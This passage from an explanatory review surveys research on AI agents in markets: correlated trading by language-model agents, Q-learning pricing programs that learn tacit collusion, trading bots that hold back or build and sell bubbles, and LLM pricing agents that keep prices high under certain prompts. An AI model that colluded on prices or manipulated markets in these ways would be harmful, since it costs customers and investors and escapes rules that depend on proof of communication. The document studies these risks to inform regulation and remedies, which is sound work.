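Li and Bandyopadhyay examined that situation in a simulated market with 15 agents, five on each of three small, freely available models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The agents differed in their cash, holdings and instructions, such as to preserve capital or seek steady income. The researchers changed only the wording of company news and recorded which agents placed orders.

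In one test, agents read either a factual announcement of a company's layoffs or a version that added explanation. The Mistral agents, a third of the group in both cases, took 14.0% of their opportunities to place an order after the factual version and 74.7% after the other. Their share of all orders in that round rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. Across the repeated runs, the whole group placed 54 more sell orders than buy orders after the factual version, and 55 more buy orders than sell orders after the version with explanation.

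A regulator who counted the models in use would have seen the same variety in both cases, but in the second case most of the orders that reached the market came from one model. The wording did not always change net sales. When a company announced that it was issuing new shares, the wording again changed which models traded, but their responses almost entirely offset one another.

The researchers also ran markets in which every agent used the same model. With the original wording of the share issue, agents in all-Mistral markets only bought after the announcement, and agents in all-Qwen markets only sold. Copies of the same model traded in the same direction even though they had different instructions and holdings. In the mixed market, trading went entirely one way in just four of 30 runs. However, the single-model markets also had different histories before the announcement, so the comparison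 does not isolate the effect of concentration on one model.

A larger, preregistered study used six new events, with 1,500 pairs of simulated markets for each. One version of each announcement gave only the facts, and the other added one favourable and one unfavourable comment. The comments shifted an average of 21% of trading decisions from one model to another, and 14% in a repeat with different wording. The models that gained were consistent in only three of the six events, so it would be hard to predict which model will dominate on a given day.

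The simulation kept so many background orders in place that the agents could barely move the price, so the results show who trades and in which direction, but not whether a crash would follow. The models were also small, but more capable models might not be more diverse. Li and Bandyopadhyay cite 2026 work by Ross and colleagues in which the decisions of more capable models were more correlated with one another.

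*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learn by trial and error instead of reading news. The researchers trained three types on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. An "arbitrageur" earned rewards for steady profit, a "manipulator" for frequent trading, and a "herd-follower" for holding more of an asset when its price had recently risen. Spells of heavy loss were most frequent and shortest among the herd-followers, and least frequent and longest among the manipulators.

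The experiment does not test whether agents herd, despite the third type's name. Each agent trained alone on recorded prices that its orders could not move, and the researchers wrote trend-following into the herd-follower's reward. The evidence is also preliminary. The paper mentions five training runs per set-up in one place and a single run in another, and it describes its findings as motivation for formal tests.

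Its price data are more informative about common triggers. All three currencies had their worst hour of the two-year sample at the same time, during a market-wide crash on 10 October 2025, when they fell by between 15.4% and 32.5%. Agents trading different currencies would still have faced the same shock.

Agents can also come to trade alike because it is profitable. De Long and colleagues showed that rational speculators may amplify the trades of investors who buy after prices rise. A speculator who expects those investors to buy tomorrow can profit by buying today, even if the asset is overpriced. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar result for learning agents trading against a formula that sets the price automatically. In this mathematical model, the group can tip from one pattern of behaviour into another. The incentive to trade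 alike comes from the market, so giving each firm a different AI model would not remove it.

### Calmer agents and different models

The more hopeful view is that software does not panic. People sell in a crash partly because they are frightened and see others selling. The Federal Reserve economists' experiment suggests that language models may at least resist copying other sellers. If so, replacing people with agents could remove one cause of correlated selling.

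Agents can also do damage by holding back. In Li and Bandyopadhyay's larger study, the added comments made every model trade less on average, and buy orders fell by more than half. Net purchases dropped from about six shares per market to roughly zero. Holding back can matter even when it is only a precaution, as it was for the trading programs that paused in the 2010 crash.

The other hopeful argument is that firms will adapt their models differently. Hall accepts that agents trained on different data, with different settings and for different time horizons, might form a market as diverse as the human one. The variance formula gives an idea of how much this would help. Suppose 10,000 agents all use one model, and r is 0.5 between any two of them. With s = 1, the standard deviation of their total action is about 7,071. Dividing the agents equally among ten unrelated models reduces it to about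 2,237, which is still about 22 times the figure for independent agents.

Agents on different models would probably still be correlated, because they would read the same news and face similar risk limits. If r between them is 0.1, the figure goes back up to about 3,742. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models millions of agents that manage clients' savings. They all follow the same four steps and use the same market data and risk models, so running them on different AI models might achieve little by itself. Their combined orders move prices, and the new prices go back into every agent's risk check, which turns the correlated response into a feedback loop.

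Different models are therefore worth having, but firms have limited ways to tell whether their models are really diverse. A firm can measure s by testing its own agent, but it cannot measure r, which depends on how its agent's orders compare with those of rivals whose models and trades it does not see.

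## Pricing and trading algorithms that learn to avoid competition

In many markets, a firm's pricing program has access to rivals' prices, although the firm usually cannot inspect their models. If the program also learns from the profit that follows each price, it may stop undercutting rivals, like the two kettle programs in the earlier example. Prices can then stay above the competitive price, the level at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round. This is tacit collusion if the sellers neither agreed to it nor exchanged messages. Most evidence that software can learn tacit collusion comes from simulations using a simple method called Q-learning.

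### Q-learning

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning in which the program keeps a table with a row for each situation it may face, called a state, and a column for each action it may take. The number in each cell, written Q(s, a), estimates the total profit from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later profits weighted less than immediate ones.

In each round the program looks up the row for its current state and usually picks the action with the highest number. It receives a profit, π, and arrives in a new state, s′. Then it updates the one cell it has just used:

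new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · (π + δ · max Q(s′, a′))

The last term, max Q(s′, a′), is the highest number in the row for the new state. The learning rate, α, sets the weight of the new experience, and the discount factor, δ, sets how much a profit in the next round is worth now. Suppose the cell holds 6.00, the program earns 0.32, and the highest number in the new row is 6.40. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new experience is worth 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.40 = 6.40, so the cell's number changes to 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 6.40 = 6.06.

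A program that always picked the highest number would learn nothing about the other actions, so it sometimes picks at random. This exploration fades over time. In the simulations below, the chance of a random choice in round t is e^(−βt). With β = 0.000004, the chance is about 67% after 100,000 rounds and about 2% after a million. Once exploration has nearly stopped, cells that the program rarely visited keep their last estimate, even if it is wrong.

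Under certain conditions, Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy for a single program in a stable environment. That guarantee no longer holds when two programs learn at once, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing.

### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learning programs into a simulated market. Each sells a product that costs 1 to make, and customers can buy either product or neither. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells this quantity:

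q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

Its profit is (p₁ − 1) · q₁. A lower price attracts only some of the rival's customers, because the products differ. The competitive price is about 1.473. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both products would charge, is about 1.925.

The programs simultaneously choose prices from 15 evenly spaced levels between about 1.43 and 1.97. They remember only the two prices from the previous round, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 states and 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells, one for each price in each state. They start with no knowledge of demand, nobody tells them to cooperate, and they cannot exchange messages.

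A seller in this market can briefly raise its profit by undercutting its rival. If both sellers charge 1.78, each earns about 0.323 a round. If one cuts its price to 1.61, it earns about 0.355 in that round, while its rival's profit falls to about 0.230. But if both keep undercutting each other, prices fall to the competitive level and each earns only about 0.223.

To measure how far the programs avoid this outcome, Calvano and colleagues use an index called the profit gain:

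Δ = (π − π_N) ÷ (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per seller after learning, π_N is the profit at the competitive price and π_M is the profit at the monopoly price. An index of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. If both sellers charge 1.78, the profit gain is (0.3230 − 0.2229) ÷ (0.3375 − 0.2229), or about 0.87. The price is about two-thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, because profit rises steeply at first and flattens near the monopoly price. A profit gain of 87% therefore slightly overstates the effect on the price customers pay.

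The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and treated learning as complete once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. This took 850,000 rounds on average with mid-range settings, about 400,000 when the programs explored little, and several million when they explored a lot. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% across the settings, and 85% in the version that the researchers examined most closely. In that version, both programs settled on the same constant price in 28% of sessions. In the others, they charged different prices or moved through a repeating cycle of prices, usually two rounds long.

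### The forced price cut

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a program that has learned badly may also overcharge. Calvano and colleagues therefore looked for a scheme of reward and punishment, in which a seller keeps its price high because a cut would provoke a costly response.

The first tests removed the conditions that such a scheme needs. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot respond to a price cut, and they made only modest extra profits. So did programs that gave little weight to future profits. With δ at 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. Even 16% overstates the effect, because the spacing of the 15 prices can by itself produce a gain of up to 12%.

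In the main test, the researchers took pairs of programs that had finished learning and forced one to undercut the other for a single round. Both then went back to their learned strategies. When the price had been 1.78, the other program cut its own price by about 13% in response, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases once later losses were included.

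"Punishment" describes this pattern without implying a motive. The program holds only a table in which the rows for unusual price pairs have their highest numbers in the low-price columns. But Calvano and colleagues argue that the pattern is more than a simple return to the earlier prices. After a small forced cut, both programs went below the forced price before recovering, which would be odd for a simple return but makes sense as a penalty.

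### High prices without punishment

Programs can also arrive at high prices because they compare the alternatives badly. In a simple example, two programs with no memory choose between the competitive and the monopoly price from the same market. Each earns about 0.22 if both charge the low price and about 0.34 if both charge the high price. If only one charges the low price, it earns about 0.37 and the other about 0.12. Each seller therefore earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does.

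But each program learns only about the price it has just charged. If the two happen to change prices at about the same time, each records that the low price earns 0.22 when the rival's price is also low, and that the high price earns 0.34 when the rival's is also high, so the high price looks better. Once exploration has faded, neither program charges a low price against a high one often enough to learn what that would earn.

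*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) brings together several earlier studies suggesting that pricing programs can reach high prices without punishing rivals that undercut them. Banchio and Mantegazza describe programs whose estimation errors become correlated because each program's profit depends on both prices. They call this spontaneous coupling, and it sustains high prices without punishment. Abada and Lambin attribute seemingly collusive outcomes to the way programs explore. Hansen and colleagues obtained high prices from programs that could not punish rivals.

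Asker and colleagues tested pricing programs that ignore the future. They had the programs update their profit estimates for every price, using what each would have earned against the rival's actual price. Prices fell to the competitive level. This is good evidence that poor exploration is what keeps prices above that level, at least for programs of this kind.

It is harder to tell whether this also explains the results of Calvano and colleagues, whose programs had a memory and looked ahead. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs in the same market, then switched learning off and examined the finished tables. They confirmed the high prices, again about two-thirds of the way to the monopoly level, and the fall and recovery after a forced price cut. But other tests fit the punishment explanation less well.

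When the researchers forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the other responded in 960 pairs by cutting its price, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered as before. Epivent and Lambin had found the same pattern earlier. A rule that punishes every departure from the usual price could produce this response, but punishing a price increase is a strange way to protect a cartel, since the increase had just made undercutting more profitable.

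The recovery is also less informative than it looks. In 89% of the pairs, every one of the 225 states eventually led back to the same prices or cycle, so those pairs would recover from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had reported nearly the same figure, 92% of sessions, and read it as a sign that the programs reliably restart cooperation. The property comes partly from training, because pairs with random tables returned to their starting prices in only 70% of trials, compared with 99% for the trained pairs. This tendency to return from any state may also explain the overshoot after small cuts. If almost any unfamiliar state leads first to low prices and then back up, prices will fall further after a small cut whether or not the fall is a penalty.

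Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable strategy against each program's frozen table. Cutting the price for a single round lost money in 92% of pairs, much as in the original study. But the most profitable strategy, which accounted for the other program's reactions over many rounds, earned 17.5% more on average than the learned behaviour. The high prices survived because neither program had tried that strategy.

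This is a demanding standard, since no learning program performs such a calculation. The researchers had also trained their pairs for a fixed period instead of waiting for behaviour to settle. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the available gain fell to 10.4%. That narrows the disagreement, but Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues maintain in *Algorithmic Collusion*, a response to Asker and colleagues, that programs which explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

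The two sides disagree more about what should count as deterrence than about the facts. The learned response makes the simplest kind of cheating unprofitable. It does not make cheating unprofitable in general, though economic theory normally requires this of a scheme that holds a cartel together. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a theoretical paper on how Q-learning firms lock in high prices, covers both incomplete learning and strategies of punishment and reward, so the cases need not all have the same cause.

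### Why the cause matters for remedies

A pricing program may keep prices high because it reliably punishes price cuts or because it has never found a profitable cut. Customers pay the same high price either way, but the law may treat the two cases differently because competition law typically targets agreements between firms. Punishing price cuts somewhat resembles taking part in an agreement, whereas failing to find a profitable cut looks more like a software defect.

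If programs keep prices high by punishing rivals that cut them, a regulator can try to disable the punishment. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes detecting and dismantling the punishment structure instead of targeting high prices directly. It relies on the original work of Calvano and colleagues for evidence that this structure exists, so the later re-test weakens the case for the remedy. Hiding rivals' prices from the programs or slowing their reactions could stop them from responding to a price cut, but programs that cannot respond at all have also ended up with high prices.

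If pricing programs fail to compete because they explore poorly, better software may fix the problem. A seller whose program finds a profitable price cut has good reason to make it, at least until its rival adapts. Calvano and colleagues similarly argue that firms would quickly drop programs that perform very badly. But an owner may not realise that a program is missing a sixth of its possible profit if profits are well above the competitive level and there is nothing to compare them with. Audits based on regret, the profit that a program passed up, aim to provide that comparison.

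Another possibility is to change which programs compete with each other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs that had stopped learning with partners from other training runs, and the average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels. The programs had adapted to one particular partner, and almost nothing they had learned carried over to a new one. But in a similar, earlier experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the programs kept learning after the exchange. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds, so new competitors would have to keep arriving for the benefit to last.

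A penalty on high prices can be applied without settling why prices are high. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes simulations by Chica and colleagues in which competing platforms learned to collude. Chica and colleagues then added a penalty to the Q-learning update whenever a platform's price exceeded market averages. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew and almost disappeared when it was large. In a real market, somebody would have to choose the benchmark, and an average of the sellers' own prices would be a poor one if they were all charging too much. Owners would also have little reason to add such a penalty voluntarily.

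### German petrol stations

Evidence from live markets is much scarcer, because firms rarely disclose how their software works and prices alone seldom reveal collusion. Automated pricing is not new, however. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon, which found that over a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015.

In the best-known field study, Assad and colleagues compared prices and competition among German petrol stations as they adopted algorithmic pricing software, which became widely available to them in 2017. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that they found evidence of algorithmic collusion, and cites similar findings by Musolff and colleagues from Amazon data. The petrol study was published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024.

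The main weakness of the study by Assad and colleagues is that they had to infer which stations had adopted the software. This is less serious if their mistakes were random, because having some adopters and non-adopters in the wrong groups would make the software's effect look smaller than it was.

Other mistakes could exaggerate the effect. Outsiders mostly see a station's prices, which also affect its margin. If a new owner changes how a station sets its prices and also aims for a higher margin, someone looking for signs of new software could mistake the change of owner for adoption and credit the software with the higher margin. The same problem arises if stations buy software because they already plan to compete less.

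Even if the software did raise margins, the study cannot settle the dispute over punishment and exploration, because it does not examine how the programs set prices. They may not have learned anything, since a fixed rule that matches every price cut within minutes also makes cutting pointless. The station that moves first has almost no time to win customers. Such a rule could keep petrol expensive without a table of estimates or random experiments. The petrol study adds evidence from real software and real customers, but it does not confirm that Q-learning works in a live market as it does in simulations.

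### Traders that hold back

In a financial market, avoiding competition can mean trading less. Suppose several traders learn that a share priced at £10 is worth £11. Each wants to buy, but their purchases push the price towards £11 and reduce the profit on every further share. If they all bought less, the price would rise more slowly and they would earn more in total. But each would be tempted to buy a little extra while the others held back.

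Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which the informed traders are Q-learning programs. The programs are given the asset's value and remember only the previous round's value and price. They trade alongside "noise traders", whose orders are unrelated to the asset's value, and investors who respond to the price but not to new information. A market maker sets the price. The programs learned, in two different ways, to trade less aggressively and earned more than competing traders would have.

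When noise traders have little influence and prices do not closely follow the asset's true value, the programs learn to respond to unusually large price movements by trading aggressively, which lowers everyone's profits. They cannot see one another's orders, but the price moves further than usual if one of them trades too much. The researchers proved that perfectly rational traders could sustain the same arrangement under these conditions.

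They also proved that a price trigger cannot work for rational traders when there is a lot of noise or when prices closely follow the true value. The price has to be informative enough to expose a cheat, but the traders' orders must not move it so much that their information loses its worth, and these requirements conflict in such markets. The programs still made extra profits there because of a bias in how they learn.

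Suppose aggressive trading earns either £10 or −£8 with equal probability, for an average of £1, while cautious trading always earns 50p. After a few early losses, a program may estimate that aggressive trading is worth less than 50p and stop doing it, so it collects no new results that could correct the estimate. If it starts with a few wins instead, it overestimates aggressive trading, but it keeps trading that way and its estimate falls back towards £1. A later run of losses can still make it stop. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and the programs drift towards too much caution, which raises all their earnings when they all do it.

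The researchers call the price trigger "artificial intelligence" and the bias "artificial stupidity". Noise makes the trigger harder to operate but strengthens the bias. This explains why *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, reports collusive profits at low and high levels of noise but not in between. A regulator could not assume that making a market noisier or quieter would restore competition.

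With a price trigger, these profits come mainly at the expense of investors who do not respond to information, and with the learning bias, mainly at the expense of noise traders. In both cases, prices also reflect the asset's value less accurately, and trading without moving the price becomes harder.

### Building a bubble and selling it

Those programs react only to what has just happened. In later work, the same three researchers gave their simulated traders a planning module so that they could anticipate how their present trades would affect later opportunities. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, October 2026), an account of the research for a general audience, describes a market that also contains trend-followers, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

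Goldstein describes a sequence that starts with a real increase in an asset's value. The planning programs buy together and push the price above the new value, which leads trend-followers to buy too. The programs then sell while the price is still too high, and it falls back to what the asset is worth. They profit both as the price rises and as it falls. The same method can be reversed to drive a price too low.

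*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the summary of a talk in March, gives two reasons why coordinated speculation is harder to sustain than the individual kind that De Long and colleagues studied. Once a bubble is large, each speculator has a reason to abandon the joint plan and sell before the others. If a large bubble never forms, the others have little opportunity to punish whoever prevented it. The programs overcame both obstacles without communicating, by using a more elaborate set of price triggers. They settled on these strategies when trend-following was strong, and the market became markedly more fragile.

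A coordinated bubble is more worrying than traders merely holding back. Both cost other investors money, but a bubble also makes prices swing, which could trigger stop-loss rules and other automatic selling elsewhere. It also resembles a practice that regulators already pursue when people do it on purpose. Goldstein argues that regulators may have to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent, since the programs can coordinate without either.

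However, the experiment's design favoured such strategies. The researchers supplied the planning module and the trend-followers, and limited how much other traders could correct the price. Real trend-followers who repeatedly lost money this way might change their strategy or run out of funds.

### How well the simulations carry over

The most obvious objection is that training takes too long. A shop that changed its price once a day would need more than 2,300 years to complete 850,000 rounds. At one change a minute, it would need about 19 months, during which costs, products and customers would change.

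Calvano and colleagues reply that their programs began raising prices long before their behaviour settled, and that they deliberately chose a slow method to see what it would eventually learn. In an experiment described in *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the field, programs that used a neural network instead of a table learned to collude sooner but made lower profits. Sellers run by language models need no training in the particular market.

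A firm could also train its program in a simulation before releasing it, but this would probably help less than it seems. Programs trained separately lost most of their coordination when they met, so two firms that had each trained in private would probably start close to competitive prices. If their programs kept learning, they could coordinate again, but this took tens of thousands of rounds in the experiment. At one price a minute, that would take weeks. Renewed coordination is therefore plausible in an online marketplace, but not for a shop that reprices every morning.

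Critics also object that the simulated sellers are too alike. The original study has stronger evidence against this objection, because varying the sellers and market conditions did not restore full competition. When one seller's costs were only a quarter of the other's, the average profit gain was still 71%. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Random changes in demand reduced it to between 70% and 80%, depending on their size, and a competitor that entered and left at random reduced it to below 60%.

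However, the sellers in those tests all used the same learning method, as did the traders in Dou and colleagues' study, which also had identical settings. The researchers say that identical programs help both kinds of trading collusion but are not strictly necessary. They add that no trader would want to introduce a better program, because the others would respond with better ones until nobody made much profit. This assumes a good deal of restraint, since a trading firm that could earn more for six months might well introduce a better program even if its rivals later caught up.

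The number of available prices strongly affects how far the programs raise prices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased it from 15 to 200 and kept the amount of training the same, the average price fell from 64% to 23% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Prices still remained above the competitive level with 200 options. More prices mean many more cells in each program's table, so the program updates each cell less often. A real shop can choose among hundreds of prices, so a simulation with 15 probably overstates how far a simple Q-learning program would raise prices there.

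Goldstein is more confident that the trading results apply to real markets. He points out that people may behave differently when they know they are in a laboratory, a problem that does not arise with programs. That is true of these programs, but the results may still not carry over, because the same program can learn something different when its rivals, its customers or the amount of noise change. Changing only the amount of noise changes his own results.

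## Language-model agents that set prices

A Q-learning program starts with an empty table and may need hundreds of thousands of rounds to fill it. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about business, including competition, mark-ups and price wars, so a shop can ask it for a sensible price on the first day. The model itself does not change as it sells. The software around it records past prices and profits, along with the model's own notes, and includes them in the next request.

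The objection that no shop could wait for the training to finish does not apply to language-model agents. But they are unpredictable in a new way, because the owner instructs them in ordinary language and the choice of words can affect the price.

### Two prompts for the same job

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language-model agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning. Two sellers offer products that cost 1 to make. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. Each run lasted 300 rounds. The researchers used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, because it did best in a preliminary test of finding the most profitable price for a single seller.

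In each round, every agent received its instructions, its production cost, its notes from the previous round, and the prices, sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds. It then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and set a price. The agents did not know the demand formula and could not exchange messages, and nobody told them that their competitor was a program.

The researchers compared two versions of the agent's instructions (the "prompt"), P1 and P2. In both, they told the agent to put long-run profit first and to explore many strategies. In P1, they added that it "should not take actions which undermine profitability". In P2, they allowed risky or aggressive experiments and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

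Across 21 runs with each prompt, prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but much higher with P1. Some P1 prices exceeded the monopoly price, and the sellers' combined profits came close to the monopoly profit. P2's remark about lower prices gave the model no new information, since P1 agents consistently said the same thing when the researchers asked them. But it did change what the agents wrote about, with P1 agents writing more about keeping prices up and reacting to the competitor, and P2 agents more about undercutting and exploring.

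A shopkeeper could write either prompt without intending collusion. A regulator would find nothing to object to in P1, so reading the instructions is a poor way to predict the result.

### How much price wars explain

Fish and colleagues suspected that the agents kept prices high to avoid a price war. They split the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and about 60% of the 221 came from P1 runs.

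This shows only that such sentences and high prices occur together. To test whether the sentences raise prices, the researchers rewound finished runs to an early round, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and asked it to set the price again. Across 3,024 trials, the new price averaged 0.039 higher than the original. The increase was 0.058 in P2 runs but only 0.020 in P1 runs, perhaps because P1 agents already tended to be cautious.

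Erasing the notes could also have changed prices, but prices fell when the researchers implanted text about undercutting and exploring, so the content of the text evidently mattered. The effect is small compared with the monopoly mark-up of about 0.93, although it covers only the next price and might build up over many rounds. Concern about price wars is therefore one cause of the high prices, but the experiment does not show that it is the main one.

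If price cuts provoke retaliation, an agent's price should fall after its rival's does. It did, but only slightly. When the rival's last price was 0.10 lower, a P1 agent's next price was about 0.01 lower on average, and a P2 agent's about 0.002 lower. These averages come mostly from ordinary price movements, so agents could still react more strongly to a large cut.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a newer and cheaper model. P1 again produced higher prices than P2, but the effect was weaker. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with P1 and 29% with P2, and the average price with P2 was below that level. Agents reacted less to the rival's price with P1 (about 0.008) than with P2 (about 0.017), the reverse of the original study. P1 therefore combined higher prices with weaker retaliation, which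 does not fit well with the view that retaliation keeps prices up. However, many of these agents had almost stopped changing their prices by the rounds that Garra measured.

### Newer models

GPT-4 is now several generations old, but Fish and colleagues report in the latest version of their paper that their results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable OpenAI model, with its reasoning effort set to high.

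Some newer models set prices above the monopoly level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar market in which GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, charged an average of 2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price and far above the monopoly price. If both sellers charge 2.31, each earns about 0.239 a round, only slightly more than the 0.223 they would earn at the competitive price and well below the 0.338 they would earn at the monopoly price.

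Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found something similar in markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four providers. When all four sellers used GPT-5-nano, prices averaged 2.62, above the monopoly price of 2.05, and the sellers earned less than they would have at the competitive price of 1.33. In four of 20 runs with Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, every seller opened at 3.00 and stayed there. The agents' notes described a stable cooperative equilibrium, but this looks more like a shared mistake than a successful cartel, because each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

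Lee set the models to reason as little as possible, so a firm that paid for a better model might avoid such mistakes. Prices might then settle closer to the monopoly price. Customers would pay less than 2.62, and the sellers would make more profit.

### Patience and information

Keppo and colleagues mostly used a small, freely available version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They ran each set-up ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. The prompt told each agent how much weight to give future profits, using a discount factor δ of 0.95 for a "patient" agent and 0 for a "myopic" one. Two patient agents settled at an average price of 1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price. Two myopic agents settled at the competitive price.

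This is what the standard theory of collusion predicts. Suppose a seller earns C per round while both keep a high price, D in the round in which it undercuts, and N in every round after that, because its rival responds by returning to the competitive price for good. Undercutting does not pay if:

δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − N)

At a shared price of 1.80, each seller earns a profit (C) of about 0.327. A seller that makes the best price cut earns about 0.364 (D), and the competitive profit (N) is 0.223. The threshold for δ is (D − C) ÷ (D − N), which is 0.037 ÷ 0.141, or about 0.26. Sellers with a δ of 0.95 are well above it, so they have ample reason to keep the price up.

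The threshold rises if the rival may fail to notice the cut. If it notices with probability ρ, the condition becomes:

δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − C + ρ · (C − N))

With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the threshold is about 0.78. If the rival never notices, no seller is patient enough.

In theory, a pair of agents cannot keep prices high by threatening retaliation if one of them is myopic or cannot see its rival's prices. In the experiments, prices fell under both conditions but stayed above the competitive level. A patient agent paired with a myopic one settled at 1.62, or 10% above that level. When both agents were patient but one could not see its rival's prices, the average was 1.58, or 7% above. With GPT-5-mini, the same two set-ups produced prices 36% and 42% above the competitive level. Something other than the threat of retaliation must at least partly explain why prices stayed above the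 competitive level, as it may for Q-learning programs.

In Lee's data, every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every agent running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 opened at 2.50. Both kinds of agent cut their prices during the first 30 rounds and then mostly stopped. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18% of the time. Many of these undercuts may have been too small to matter. But if one seller drops to 1.50 while the other three charge the monopoly price, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34, so a seller that tested whether its rivals would respond to a cut could have done well.

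High prices can therefore result from starting high and stopping too soon. The starting point may come from the prompt's instruction to choose a price between 0 and 5, since Claude's opening price is the midpoint of that range.

### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient agents. They compared every result with 1.47, the competitive price for *two* sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, so this comparison understates how far prices rose above the competitive level in the larger markets. The last two columns below correct for this, using the same demand formula.

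| Sellers | Average price | Increase over 1.47 | Competitive price for that number of sellers | Increase over that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers did better than two. Their price of 2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for three products in this market, but the agents might have chosen it just because it is a round number. Prices took more than twice as long to settle with four sellers as with two or three.

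With five sellers, prices never settled, and Keppo and colleagues conclude that sustained collusion did not emerge. Their test for settling required the prices of every pair of sellers to stay within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, which is harder to meet with five sellers (ten pairs) than with two (one pair). The figure for five sellers is also the lowest price on offer in the final round, so the average was probably higher. Adding sellers lowered prices, but five sellers were not enough to bring them down to the competitive level.

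### Sellers with different software

When one seller used DeepSeek and the other used Q-learning, prices did not settle within 1,000 rounds. The lowest price at the end was 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8% above when it kept learning. Keppo and colleagues attribute this to incompatible methods, since a Q-learning program cannot interpret a steady price as an offer to cooperate.

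A simpler explanation is that each Q-learning program faced a new partner. Each had trained against another Q-learning program, and such programs also lose most of their coordination when paired with a Q-learning program they did not train against. The experiment does not separate the effect of a different method from the effect of a new partner, and 1,000 rounds give a Q-learning program little time to adapt.

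Using different language models is less reliable protection. A larger and a smaller version of DeepSeek settled at 1.78, almost as high as two copies of the larger one, though the mixed pair took more than twice as long. Lee tested this more thoroughly by filling the market's four places with one, two or four different models, and running each combination 20 times. The results below are profit gains, where 100% is the monopoly profit.

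Markets with only Claude agents reached 79%, those with only Gemini agents 72%, and those with only DeepSeek agents 24%. Two Gemini and two Claude agents together reached 92%. Gemini's high opening price seems to have led the other agents to charge more. But in mixed markets Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it and took more of the customers. If owners noticed this, some might switch to DeepSeek, which could make their markets more competitive.

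The market with one agent of each model came close to full competition, with a profit gain of 2% and an average price of 1.41, but three of its 20 runs still ended near the monopoly profit. The difference from the average single-model market was no longer statistically significant after Lee corrected for testing several mixtures. The low profits may also be due to GPT-5-nano, whose prices rarely settled in any market. Lee did not test a mixture of the other three models without it, so the effect of diversity may be smaller than it seems.

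These results apply most directly to markets where two or three sellers watch each other's prices and use the same or similar models. Lee notes a similar pattern among German petrol stations. In places with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. An airline route with two carriers might be another such market, and Delta already uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares.

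None of these experiments had more than five sellers, and all the sellers had equal costs and faced steady demand. An online marketplace can have dozens of sellers, who have different costs, run out of stock and may have people who override the software. The evidence suggests that prices in such a large and varied market would stay well below the monopoly level. But dozens of sellers may still depend on three or four model providers, or on one popular pricing tool that uses the same prompt for all of them.

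### Prompts optimised for profit

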